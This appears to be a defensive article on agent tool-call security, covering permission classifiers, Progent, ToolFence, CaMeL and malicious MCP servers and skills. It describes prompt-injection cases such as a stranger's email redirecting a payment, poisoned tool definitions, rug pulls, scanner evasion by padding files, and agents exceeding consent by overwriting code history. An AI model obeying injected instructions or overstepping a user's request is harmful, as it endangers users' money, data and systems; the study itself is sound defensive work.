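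Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Leaving out the agent's text prevents the agent from arguing that a call is safe, and leaving out tool results keeps injected instructions away from the classifier. For example, if a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for the post. The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from, such as whether the account number in a payment came from a genuine bill or a stranger's email.

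Anthropic published error rates for the quick stage alone and for the full classifier:

| Error | Calls tested | Quick stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless call | 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missing an action that exceeded the user's request | 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missing an attempt to send data out | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

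The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of important systems with auto mode. It later strengthened the classifier against synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

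Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, reports that researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich wrote 128 requests for four routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches. They varied how clearly the requests named the target and how much damage a mistake could cause. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with some human checking. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and many vague requests, so the 81.0% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Together the results suggest that the classifier works far better when users state clearly what they want.

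The classifier also contributed little to auto mode's perfect result in the Trajectory Labs injection test, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review in Codex, lowered the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

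### One payment under four rules

Suppose Ana tells her assistant: "Pay Harlow Print $480. The account number is in `harlow-october.pdf`." The assistant reads the PDF, then looks through her inbox for any messages about the bill. One email, from a stranger, claims that Harlow has changed banks and gives a new account number. The model believes it and writes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_money",
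  "arguments": { "recipient": "ACCOUNT-FROM-EMAIL", "amount": 480 }
}
```

The correct call would differ only in the account number.

| Rule | What happens to this call | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Allow `send_money` | It runs | Any amount to anyone |
| Allow it only for accounts on a saved list | The rule blocks it | A payment to the wrong supplier on the list |
| Before the agent reads anything, limit the task to one payment of $480 | It runs, because Ana's request didn't include an account number | One payment of $480 to anyone |
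| Also require the account number to come from the PDF | The rule blocks it | A payment to an account that an attacker put in the PDF |

A saved list is simple and effective for a studio that always pays the same suppliers, but somebody has to update it before the studio pays a new one. Deriving limits from the request avoids that work and keeps the attacker from influencing the limits, but they can contain only what Ana said. If she had typed the account number, the third rule would have been enough. The fourth rule covers the more common case, in which the user tells the agent where to look. It requires software that records the source of each value.

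### Progent: rules that can't widen without approval

Progent derives its rules from the user's request and then adjusts them as the agent learns more:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model reads Ana's request and the tool definitions, then writes a policy. It might allow the assistant to read the PDF, search for emails about Harlow and make a payment of $480.
2. Ordinary software compares each call with the policy. It applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent gets an error message explaining the refusal.
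3. After each call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without reading the result. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the new policy with the old one.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

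*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't, the change is an expansion and needs approval. A malicious email could lead the model to propose adding a tool that forwards the inbox, but the solver would classify this as an expansion and someone would have to approve it. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement.

An automatic change can still be unsafe despite the guarantee. If Ana's first policy allows a payment to any account, the model should narrow it to Harlow's account after reading the PDF. But if the stranger's email misleads the model, it may narrow the policy to the stranger's account instead. The solver would accept this because the old policy already allowed that payment. A first policy that allowed no payments would protect Ana better, because allowing one would then require her approval.

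Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated attacks, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks that promote one legitimate hotel over another, because such attacks stay within what the user's task permits.

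In the main tests, every expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore never blocked a new permission, and the low attack success rates show how well the model wrote policies rather than how much the guarantee contributed. Most of the protection came from the first policy, since attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5% without any updates. It was zero when a careful reviewer examined the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a user who reviewed them would see far fewer prompts than one who approved every call.

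### ToolFence: permission for a value from a named source

ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues built, adds the fourth rule. A language model reads only Ana's request and the host's reviewed list of tools, then writes a set of permissions. The one for the payment might amount to this:

```text
tool:       send_money
amount:     480, as stated in Ana's request
recipient:  the account number returned by reading harlow-october.pdf
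uses:       1
```

When the agent proposes the payment, a monitor with no language model compares each sensitive argument with its permitted value or source. The account number from the email fails this check because it didn't come from the PDF. The monitor also checks that the agent has reached the right stage of the task and has a permitted use left. It reserves that use before the payment begins, so two simultaneous calls can't both claim it.

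Li and colleagues represent this with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as events occur. Ana's permission is a token that the payment uses up. Tool results go to a separate place, where they can supply a value but never become a permission.

Sometimes the agent needs to make a call that the original permissions don't cover, such as searching a shared drive for the file. Another language model then reviews the proposed call. If it approves, ToolFence adds a permission for that call, and the agent must propose it again so that the monitor can check it.

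Li and colleagues measured how many unauthorised calls a monitor would let through as they added rules. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, checking only the tool let through 89.3% of them. Also checking the source of each value lowered this to 84.5%, adding the stage of the task to 45.2%, and limiting the number of uses to 6.0%. The monitor accepted every legitimate call at every step. Checking sources had a small effect partly because the researchers had added many repeated or out-of-order calls to the test.

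The remaining errors all came from one task, in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. A rule based on where data came from can't catch this, because the account came from the user, whose instructions the agent should follow.

### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. For Ana's payment, a simplified version might be:

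```python
bill = read_file("harlow-october.pdf")
account = ask_reader("Find the account number", bill)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=480)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. `ask_reader` passes the bill to a second model, which can extract the account number but has no tools. The planning model never sees the bill's contents. If the bill contains an instruction to email the payroll to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it, but it can only return text, and the program has no line that sends an email. The stranger's message about a new account has no effect either, because this program never opens the inbox.

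Even with a fixed plan, a tampered bill could supply the attacker's account number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from. Before a tool runs, it can apply a policy that someone has to write in advance, such as requiring Ana's approval to pay any account she hasn't paid before.

A poisoned tool definition is harder for CaMeL to stop, because the planning model trusts tool descriptions. When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on MCPTox with Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 38.1% without a defence. Connecting an unfamiliar server to a CaMeL agent lets the server's author write part of what the planner reads.

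Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when one CaMeL agent hands work to another. They asked a main agent to send a coworker a summary of job applications. One helper fetched the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent and this helper both handled the result as untrusted data. But when the main agent put the summary into its request to a second helper, that helper treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to its program.

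The researchers' solution sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo they adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The flaw is real, but few of the benchmark's attacks exploited it. The agents also completed fewer tasks with separate channels, though the drop was smaller for stronger models.

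### Hiding tools until a task needs them

The systems above judge a call after the model has proposed it. Iyer and Babu's Risk-Aware Causal Gating instead hides a risky tool from the model until the agent is ready to use it. Each tool has a risk level and a list of facts that must be true before it can be used. Risky tools also have a list of required authorisations. The model can see `send_money` only if the payment is a necessary next step and a trusted action, such as Ana's confirmation, has authorised it.

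When there are several ways to finish a task, the method picks the sequence with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + *λ* × total risk

A read-only step has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action 4. The operator sets *λ* according to how cautious the agent should be. At the default of 2, one irreversible step scores 9, the same as nine read-only steps, so the agent will take several extra read-only steps to avoid deleting something.

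Hiding a tool works only if the host also refuses calls to hidden tools and the authorisation comes from a trusted source. Iyer and Babu found that the defence failed when they let injected text supply the authorisation. Once the payment tool is visible, this method does not check the recipient. In Ana's case, it would keep a malicious email from triggering a payment while the assistant was only summarising her inbox, but it would not stop a payment to the wrong account after she had confirmed that a payment should go ahead.

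### Security and completed tasks

| Defence | Test and model | Attack success, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% to 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% to 3.9% | Roughly unchanged |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% to 0.0% | 66.3% to 64.3% |
| ToolFence | MCPTox, Qwen3-max | 38.1% to 6.1% | 67.2% to 65.4% |
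| ToolFence | AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3% to 29.4% | 62.4% to 61.1% |
| CaMeL, run by Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% to 0.0% | 66.3% to 43.1% |
| Risk-based hiding | RiskGate, seven models | No injected call to a hidden high-risk tool | Maintained on tasks that needed authorisation |

The rows don't form a ranking. AgentDojo attacks succeeded against undefended agents 39.9% of the time in one study and 21.2% in the other, because the models and attacks differed. Iyer and Babu built RiskGate to test their own method. The ToolFence and CaMeL results on AgentDojo used the same model and attacks, but ToolFence's developers ran both, and another team might have configured CaMeL better.

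On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. A slowdown like CaMeL's, from 6 seconds to 82, would be tolerable for a monthly payment run but not for most conversations.

ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, which spreads an attack over several records that the agent reads during a long task. Each record makes the next step look like part of the job. The reviewing model may then approve a permission that is too broad, and the monitor will enforce it as approved.

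### When the limits are wrong

Progent and ToolFence have a language model write the rules and ordinary software enforce them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people also make mistakes when writing them by hand. A hostile tool result could also lead the model to relax the rules during a task. Progent's latest version requires approval for such a change, so this part of the objection now applies mainly to users who approve everything.

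When a model wrote Progent's policies, most of the failures on ASB involved malicious tools that seemed relevant to the task and had names and descriptions like those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Progent's policy writer also reads the tool definitions, so someone who poisons a definition may be able to influence the policy before any call. ToolFence avoids this by giving its policy writer only the reviewed list, but then somebody has to review each tool.

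Ambiguous requests cause trouble even when the model makes no mistake. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to do everything on the to-do list in an email. The agent can't know which tools it will need until it reads the list, and then the limits on its tool use depend on text that someone else wrote. A website that sends a login code to the user's inbox raises the same problem, since the agent has to follow its instructions to finish logging in. If Ana says "sort out the supplier bills", software can't derive an exact payee or amount from that. It can allow a lot, ask her questions or refuse, and a short question about the payee usually causes the least trouble.

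Strict rules also block useful work. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. When they removed its reviewing model, the agent could no longer gain permissions missing from its original set. Attack success barely changed, from 5.1% to 4.8%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence. Removing the checks on arguments instead raised attack success to 24.0% and left task completion about the same. An agent therefore needs a way to gain permissions during a task, and checking arguments makes this much less dangerous.

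### When permitted calls add up to harm

Checking calls one at a time can miss harm that builds up across them. Suppose a rule lets Ana's assistant make supplier payments of up to $500 each without asking. Twenty fake invoices for $450 would each pass, and the studio would lose $9,000. Disclosures can add up in the same way when each reveals one detail about a client.

In their September 2026 review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorising agents and compared them with existing methods. The two main gaps they identified were limits on accumulated effects, which remained especially neglected, and enforcement at the moment of the call. They also want each important action to be traceable to someone's instructions, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. Few of the deployments they found reliably met all three conditions.

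ToolFence limits how often an agent can use a permission, which would prevent it from paying one bill twice. But it issues new permissions for each task, so its limits don't cap total use across tasks.

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a budget for extra access. The agent starts with little access and can borrow more, with more powerful access using more of the budget. Their example weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Borrowing also uses more of the budget as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. If *φ* is the share of the combination that the session has already held, the amount used is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *φ*). The multiplier is 1.5 after the session has held one of the three properties and 3 after it has held two. The system refuses the third property outright. The agent can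 see how much of the budget each request would use and can give up access it no longer needs. Borrowed access also expires by itself.

Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the idea. It also charges for how long an agent holds access, not for what the agent does with it, so the charge for one loan of access would be no higher if the agent made twenty payments instead of one. They cite another 2026 proposal, the Irreversibility Budget, which charges for each action according to the loss it would leave behind and sets a limit for each period.

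Spending is the easiest thing to limit, because amounts can be added. A host could cap an assistant's payments at $1,000 a day, but two assistants with separate caps could spend $2,000. The bank or accounting service is a better place to track the total, since every payment passes through it, whichever agent made the call. Private information is harder to limit because it has no common unit, and an agent may disclose details to twenty companies, none of which sees everything it disclosed.

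## Judging an unfamiliar tool before and after installation

Rules about calls limit what an agent can do with a tool, but someone first has to decide whether to connect it. Suppose Ana needs to turn scanned contracts into text and finds a document converter that nobody she knows has used.

### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the author claims the tool does | Whether the code matches the claim |
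| Publisher | Who answers for the tool, if the identity is real | Whether that person is honest and still controls the account |
| Source code | What the version Ana reads would do | Whether the package she installs came from that code |
| Dependencies | Whose other code runs along with the tool | What those authors will release next |
| Requested scopes | The most the tool can do with that token | What it will do within that limit, and what local code can reach without a token |
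| A run in a sandbox | What the tool did with those inputs on that day | What it does with other inputs, or next month |

Scopes differ from the other kinds of evidence because the service that holds the data enforces them. A token that can only read one folder can't be used to delete another, no matter who wrote the converter. The other evidence helps Ana predict how the author and the code will behave, and she may be wrong.

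Two signs that people rely on, a harmless-sounding name and a high download count, are very weak evidence that a tool is safe. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on named `math-calculator` that gave an attacker a command line on the user's machine. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, warns that publishers can inflate download counts and reports that many malicious add-ons collected significant numbers of downloads before they were removed.

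### Why a clean test run proves little

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads) from two public registries. They searched these for suspicious patterns, then ran each of the 4,287 skills that matched in a container with fake passwords and keys as bait, calling it several times within a 60-second limit. In these runs, 762 skills did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious.

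The researchers then examined 413 of the 4,130 skills they hadn't confirmed. In 93.2% of them they found triggers that hadn't fired within the 60 seconds. Another 1.9% were real attacks that needed more than one session. If the sample was representative, the test runs missed about 80 such attacks, half as many as they caught. (A dormant trigger isn't proof of malice, since plenty of honest software has code that runs only under certain conditions.)

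A document converter's developer could design it to misbehave only on documents that contain the word "payroll", and a test without such a document would miss the problem. A short test can also miss random misbehavior. If a tool misbehaves at random on one call in a hundred, a test of 50 calls has about a 60% chance of missing it.

A test is better at ruling tools out than at showing they are safe. If the converter contacts an unknown address while converting a blank page, Ana has good reason to reject it.

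### The postmark-mcp package

Companies use Postmark to send email from their own software. Postmark keeps an official MCP server on GitHub but, according to its *Security Alert*, hadn't published that server on npm. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark copied the official code and uploaded it to npm as `postmark-mcp`.

The package installed a working server that let users' assistants send email through Postmark. The server received the full text of every message, including any invoices and password resets. Because it ran locally, it normally also had the same access to the machine as the user.

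In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own address. The security company Koi found the line after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour and its researchers read the code. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Existing installations kept working and kept sending copies of users' emails to the developer.

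Most checks on individual calls would have missed this. The model wrote the correct recipient and the tool's code added the extra address afterwards, so a permission prompt or a rule about arguments wouldn't have caught the change. A sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark probably wouldn't have helped either, because the copy was part of a message that the tool was meant to send there. But asking Postmark whether the npm package was official would have exposed it.

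The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The 15 clean versions therefore span about two days. This doesn't support Koi's account of the case as a betrayal of long-standing trust, with clean versions that became part of developers' daily work. It also shows that a long version history can take little effort to fake.

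Koi's estimate of the damage is also uncertain. It assumes 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use, which gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and Koi calls its own figures a guess. Postmark did confirm the theft, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, lists the same version.

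### How skills differ from executable tools

A skill is a folder that contains a file called `SKILL.md` and often scripts. According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads the skill's name and description when a session starts. If the user's request matches the description, the agent loads the rest of the instructions and then runs whatever code they call for.

| | Executable tool | Skill |
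|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | A definition, then results | Instructions for a whole task, then any output from the scripts |
| What does the work | The tool's code | The agent, with tools it already has, plus any scripts |
| Whose access it uses | That of its own process or token | The agent's |
| What a policy can check | The call to the tool | The calls the agent makes while it follows the instructions |

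A skill can cause harm without any code by telling the agent to read a private file and post the contents somewhere. In the malicious skills Liu and colleagues studied, 84.2% of the dangerous elements were in `SKILL.md` and only 8.5% in scripts. An author can also split an attack between the instructions and a script. The instructions might have the agent download a settings file, and an ordinary-looking script might then run what it contains. A reviewer who read only one of them could miss the attack.

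A local MCP server has the same access to Ana's laptop as a skill's scripts do. Liu and colleagues contrast skills, which run with the user's privileges, with MCP servers, whose code they say runs on separately administered machines. Their description is true only of remote servers.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messages. Users and the agents themselves get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

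The skills were disguised as video summarisers, cryptocurrency trackers and Gmail connectors. The "Prerequisites" section of their instructions told the reader to install a helper program first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus software couldn't scan. On a Mac, it was a command to paste into the terminal.

The helper was the actual malware, and it ran with the access of the user's account. The Mac version belonged to the Atomic Stealer family, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of crypto wallet. The Windows version could record what the user typed.

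The other six skills used different methods. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, but a backdoor around line 180 opened when somebody ran a search, so a tester who only installed them would have seen nothing wrong. Another skill, presented as a weather tool, read the file where the agent kept its keys and sent it to an outside site.

Koi tells the story in the voice of an OpenClaw agent named Alex, which had been installing skills regularly and asked who was vetting them. Its operator, the researcher Oren Yomtov, validated the findings. Estimates of the size of the problem vary a lot:

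| Study | Where the skills came from | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | ClawHub | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | Two registries that index GitHub | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

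The studies counted different things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included only skills they had confirmed by hand, and didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. Liu and colleagues included only skills that behaved harmfully during a test run, and covered different registries. The counts are also a poor measure of the number of attackers. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub.

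Reporting malicious skills didn't get them all removed immediately. On 5 February, eight of the 76 that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had confirmed were still available. ClawHub then began screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and with its own ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the screening hadn't blocked. (Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product, so it isn't an independent check on Koi.) The author of one of the five skills had put the attack at the top of a file and added 22 megabytes of filler, since many scanners skip very large files. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

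### Rug pulls

A rug pull is a change to a tool's definition or behaviour after someone has approved it. *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits Invariant Labs with first describing the attack. *MCP-38* lists several forms. The tool's author can replace a harmless description with a poisoned one, send calls to a different server, put a backdoor behind the same interface, or change the tool in steps too small to notice. The author of a dependency can also change the tool's behaviour without the tool's author knowing.

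*ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that a user installs and approves. The tool's author later makes it search the Documents folder for financial files and upload them, but leaves the version number at 1.0 so that the host won't ask for approval again.

According to *ChainWatch* (2026), MCP gives hosts no built-in way to detect a changed definition and doesn't require anyone to log tool calls. A user who discovers a rug pull may therefore not be able to tell when it began. Change notifications don't help, because a malicious author can leave them out.

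Some skills can change their behavior without being updated. One that Unit 42 found, `money-radar`, offered advice on banks and brokers. Each time it ran, it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and recommend them using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice at any time by editing the list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar design in a skill from the website Moltbook. Every few hours, the agent checked the site for a new version of the skill and replaced its instructions if it found one. They warn that this would let the site's operator take over the agents of 1.5 million users, though they don't accuse the operator of doing so. Someone who reviewed the skill on the day of installation would learn little about the instructions the agent might follow a week later.

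### Pinned packages, latest versions and remote servers

How easily an author can carry out a rug pull depends on how the user installed the tool. Pinning means choosing one exact version.

| | Local package, pinned | Local package, always the latest | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the code changes | Ana | The publisher, or a thief with the publisher's account | The operator |
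| When a change takes effect | When Ana updates | When the host next starts the package | On the next call |
| What Ana can inspect | The code she runs | The code she runs today | Definitions and results |
| What can change without her | Unpinned dependencies, and anything the code downloads | The whole package as well | Everything, and differently for each user |
| Who installs security fixes | Ana | The package manager | The operator |

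Pinning keeps a tool at the version the user chose, so it helps only if that version is safe. A user who had pinned `postmark-mcp` at version 1.0.15 would have kept a clean copy, while one who always ran the latest version could have had the malicious one within a day. But a user who had pinned 1.0.16 would have gone on sending copies of every email, even after the developer deleted the package.

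Waiting before installing a new release is another easy precaution. OSV published its entry on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared, so a two-week delay would have avoided that version. But waiting also delays security fixes, such as the one for mcp-remote.

A remote server gives Ana the least to inspect. She can limit what she sends and which token she grants, but she can't pin the server's code.

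### An approval that outlived the command

A host can weaken its user's approval even when the tool's package hasn't changed. The coding agent Cursor used to ask for approval once before starting an MCP server listed in a project's configuration file. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report for the security company Check Point, showed that Cursor linked this approval to the server's name, not to the command stored under it.

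Suppose a colleague adds this harmless entry to a shared project, and the user approves it:

```json
"build-helper": { "command": "echo", "args": ["ready"] }
```

A week later, an attacker who can edit the project changes the entry:

```json
"build-helper": { "command": "unreviewed-program", "args": [] }
```

The name had not changed, so Cursor ran the new command without an approval prompt, and ran it again each time the user opened the project. In a demonstration, Charikov and colleagues used this to get a command line on the victim's machine.

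According to the official description, reproduced in CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*, the attacker first needed either permission to write to a branch the victim used or a way to write files on the victim's machine. A dishonest colleague has the branch permission, and so does anyone who steals a colleague's account.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. This is the right rule for the command itself, but if the approved entry runs a script in the project, an attacker can edit the script without triggering a new prompt.

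### What registries, signatures and hashes prove

| Check | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Listing in a registry | Someone uploaded a package under this name | That the name belongs to the company it suggests |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this file | That the holder is honest or the code is safe |
| Hash of the definition | The model reads the text that the user approved | That the code behind it is the same |
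| Hash of the package | The code is the version someone reviewed | That the review was good, or that the code won't download more |
| Vulnerability scan | The scanner found no flaw on its list | That the author meant no harm |

npm has two kinds of package names, which causes confusion. The account that owns `@company` controls every name under it, such as `@company/tool`, but anyone can register a plain name that is still free. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package from June 2026 called `mcp-server-postgres`, the plain version of an official server's name. Its code ran during installation and sent out data, including the computer's name.

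A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Hosts can store one for each tool definition and ask the user for approval again when it no longer matches, which would expose a poisoned description added later. This check wouldn't have caught `postmark-mcp`, because according to Koi the developer changed only the line that copied the emails. A hash of the whole package would have changed, but it also changes with every legitimate update, so someone still has to read what changed in the code.

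ETDI proposes access policies and OAuth-backed tool definitions to prevent impersonation and rug pulls. Verifying publishers would make it harder for a stranger to pose as Postmark, but it wouldn't stop a real publisher from turning dishonest.

A vulnerability scan checks for known flaws, which malicious code may not contain. The security company ReversingLabs' page on *postmark-mcp* version 1.0.18 lists no known vulnerabilities or exposed secrets, but it also lists malware that the company's analysts had confirmed.

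### How often scanners are right

Guo and colleagues compared nine scanners for skills, in 12 configurations, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones from ClawHub that they treated as harmless. Of the malicious skills, 3,214 were artificial and 703 were real. A language model wrote the artificial ones to cover many kinds of attack, and the researchers kept only those whose attack worked in a sandbox.

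| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Real malicious skills caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) | 97.0% of the most common type |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) | 98.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | 87.9% |

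VirusTotal did well on the real malicious skills because most of them delivered known malware through a fake prerequisite. It caught 99.3% of these but only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials in other ways. Its very low false-alarm rate also makes it look more accurate than it is, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which by then used VirusTotal.

Some scanners catch far fewer attacks made of instructions than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate fell from 99.2% for code to 74.8% for instructions, and the rate for Cisco's version without a language model fell from 46.9% to 18.7%. Guo and colleagues write that even the strongest scanner collapses on attacks made of instructions, but in their own results Sentry's full version caught 97.6% of them.

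When most skills are harmless, most warnings can be false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 skills are malicious, close to the share that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed. At the measured rates, Sentry's scanner would catch about 197 of them but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 13 would be correct. A clean result would be more informative, lowering the chance that a skill is malicious from 2% to about 0.04%. A clean result from VirusTotal would lower it only to 1.6%.

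Those estimates assume that attackers don't adapt. A real author can run a public scanner and edit the skill until it passes.

Snyk's own results look much better than the ones above. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their scanner's most serious warnings caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace. But they found those malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner had flagged, so the test left out any it missed.

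Security tools built for other purposes did badly on skills. Guo and colleagues tested five package scanners, which look for malicious code, and six prompt-injection defences, which look for malicious text. One of the injection defences, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill, whether malicious or harmless. Judging a skill requires comparing its code and instructions with its advertised task, because installing a helper program may be a normal step in one skill and an attack in another. Even a perfect scanner of single tools would miss harm that arises only when tools are combined. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) makes this point about MCP servers that are each benign.

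### Agents that install their own tools

An agent that looks for its own tools may judge a tool mainly by the same description that attracted it. MCPXKIT describes attackers who give a malicious tool the same name as a real one and claim in its description that the original is out of date. Koi found 29 malicious skills on ClawHub with names similar to that of the marketplace's own program, and 28 that posed as automatic updaters.

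The agent may also carry out the installation steps. A person might find it odd that a video summariser needs a password-protected program from a stranger's account, but an agent may treat this as one more step in the task. Alex, the agent who narrates the story from the vendor Koi, admits that when a skill calls for a prerequisite, "you do it", although this story doesn't show how often agents comply.

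*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) notes that a harmless-looking skill can tell the agent to download an openly malicious one. A reviewer who examined only the first skill would find no malware. The paper reports 82 skills that hid a malicious purpose behind legitimate-looking functions.

Removing a malicious skill may not undo the damage. Guo and colleagues describe a skill called `project-init` whose setup script added a command to the agent's own settings. Every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, whether or not the user called the skill again.

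Koi's remedy was a skill named Clawdex, which lets an agent check other skills against a list of known malicious ones before installing them. Clawdex can catch repeats of known attacks, but the agent first has to find the real Clawdex, and by 16 February Koi had found fake security scanners among the malicious skills.

A safer arrangement lets the agent search for tools and propose one, but leaves installation to a person or to software that accepts only reviewed, pinned versions. The approval request should show the publisher, the exact version, the launch command and the access the tool will have. Waiting for approval slows the agent the first time it needs a tool, but it can then use the approved version without asking again.

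### One document converter in four settings

Suppose Ana can't find out whether the converter's author is honest, but she still has to convert her contracts. The table shows what she would risk with one scanned contract, depending on how she runs the converter. The sandbox gives the converter a read-only copy of the contract and an empty folder for the result.

| Setting | What the converter receives | Worst direct harm | Influence its output still has on the agent |
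|---|---|---|---|
| Local, with Ana's full access | The contract, every file her account can open, stored keys and the network | It steals or destroys her files, and installs a program that keeps running | False text or hidden instructions can redirect the agent's other tools |
| Local, in a sandbox without network access | The contract | It returns a false conversion, or a file built to attack the program that opens it | The same |
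| Remote, with one uploaded file | The contract and the details of the request | The operator keeps, sells or publishes the contract | The same, and the operator can change the output from one call to the next |
| Remote, with a broad token for her document storage | The contract and everything the token can reach until it expires or Ana revokes it | The operator copies, alters or deletes all her documents | The same, and the operator can plant instructions in documents the agent will read later |

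The sandbox is the best choice for a confidential contract, because the converter has no direct way to send it anywhere. For a public brochure, uploading one file may be easier and carries little risk for Ana. The broad token is hard to justify in either case, since converting one document doesn't require access to the others. Running the converter locally with full access is reasonable only if she has strong reasons to trust both the code and whoever can update it.

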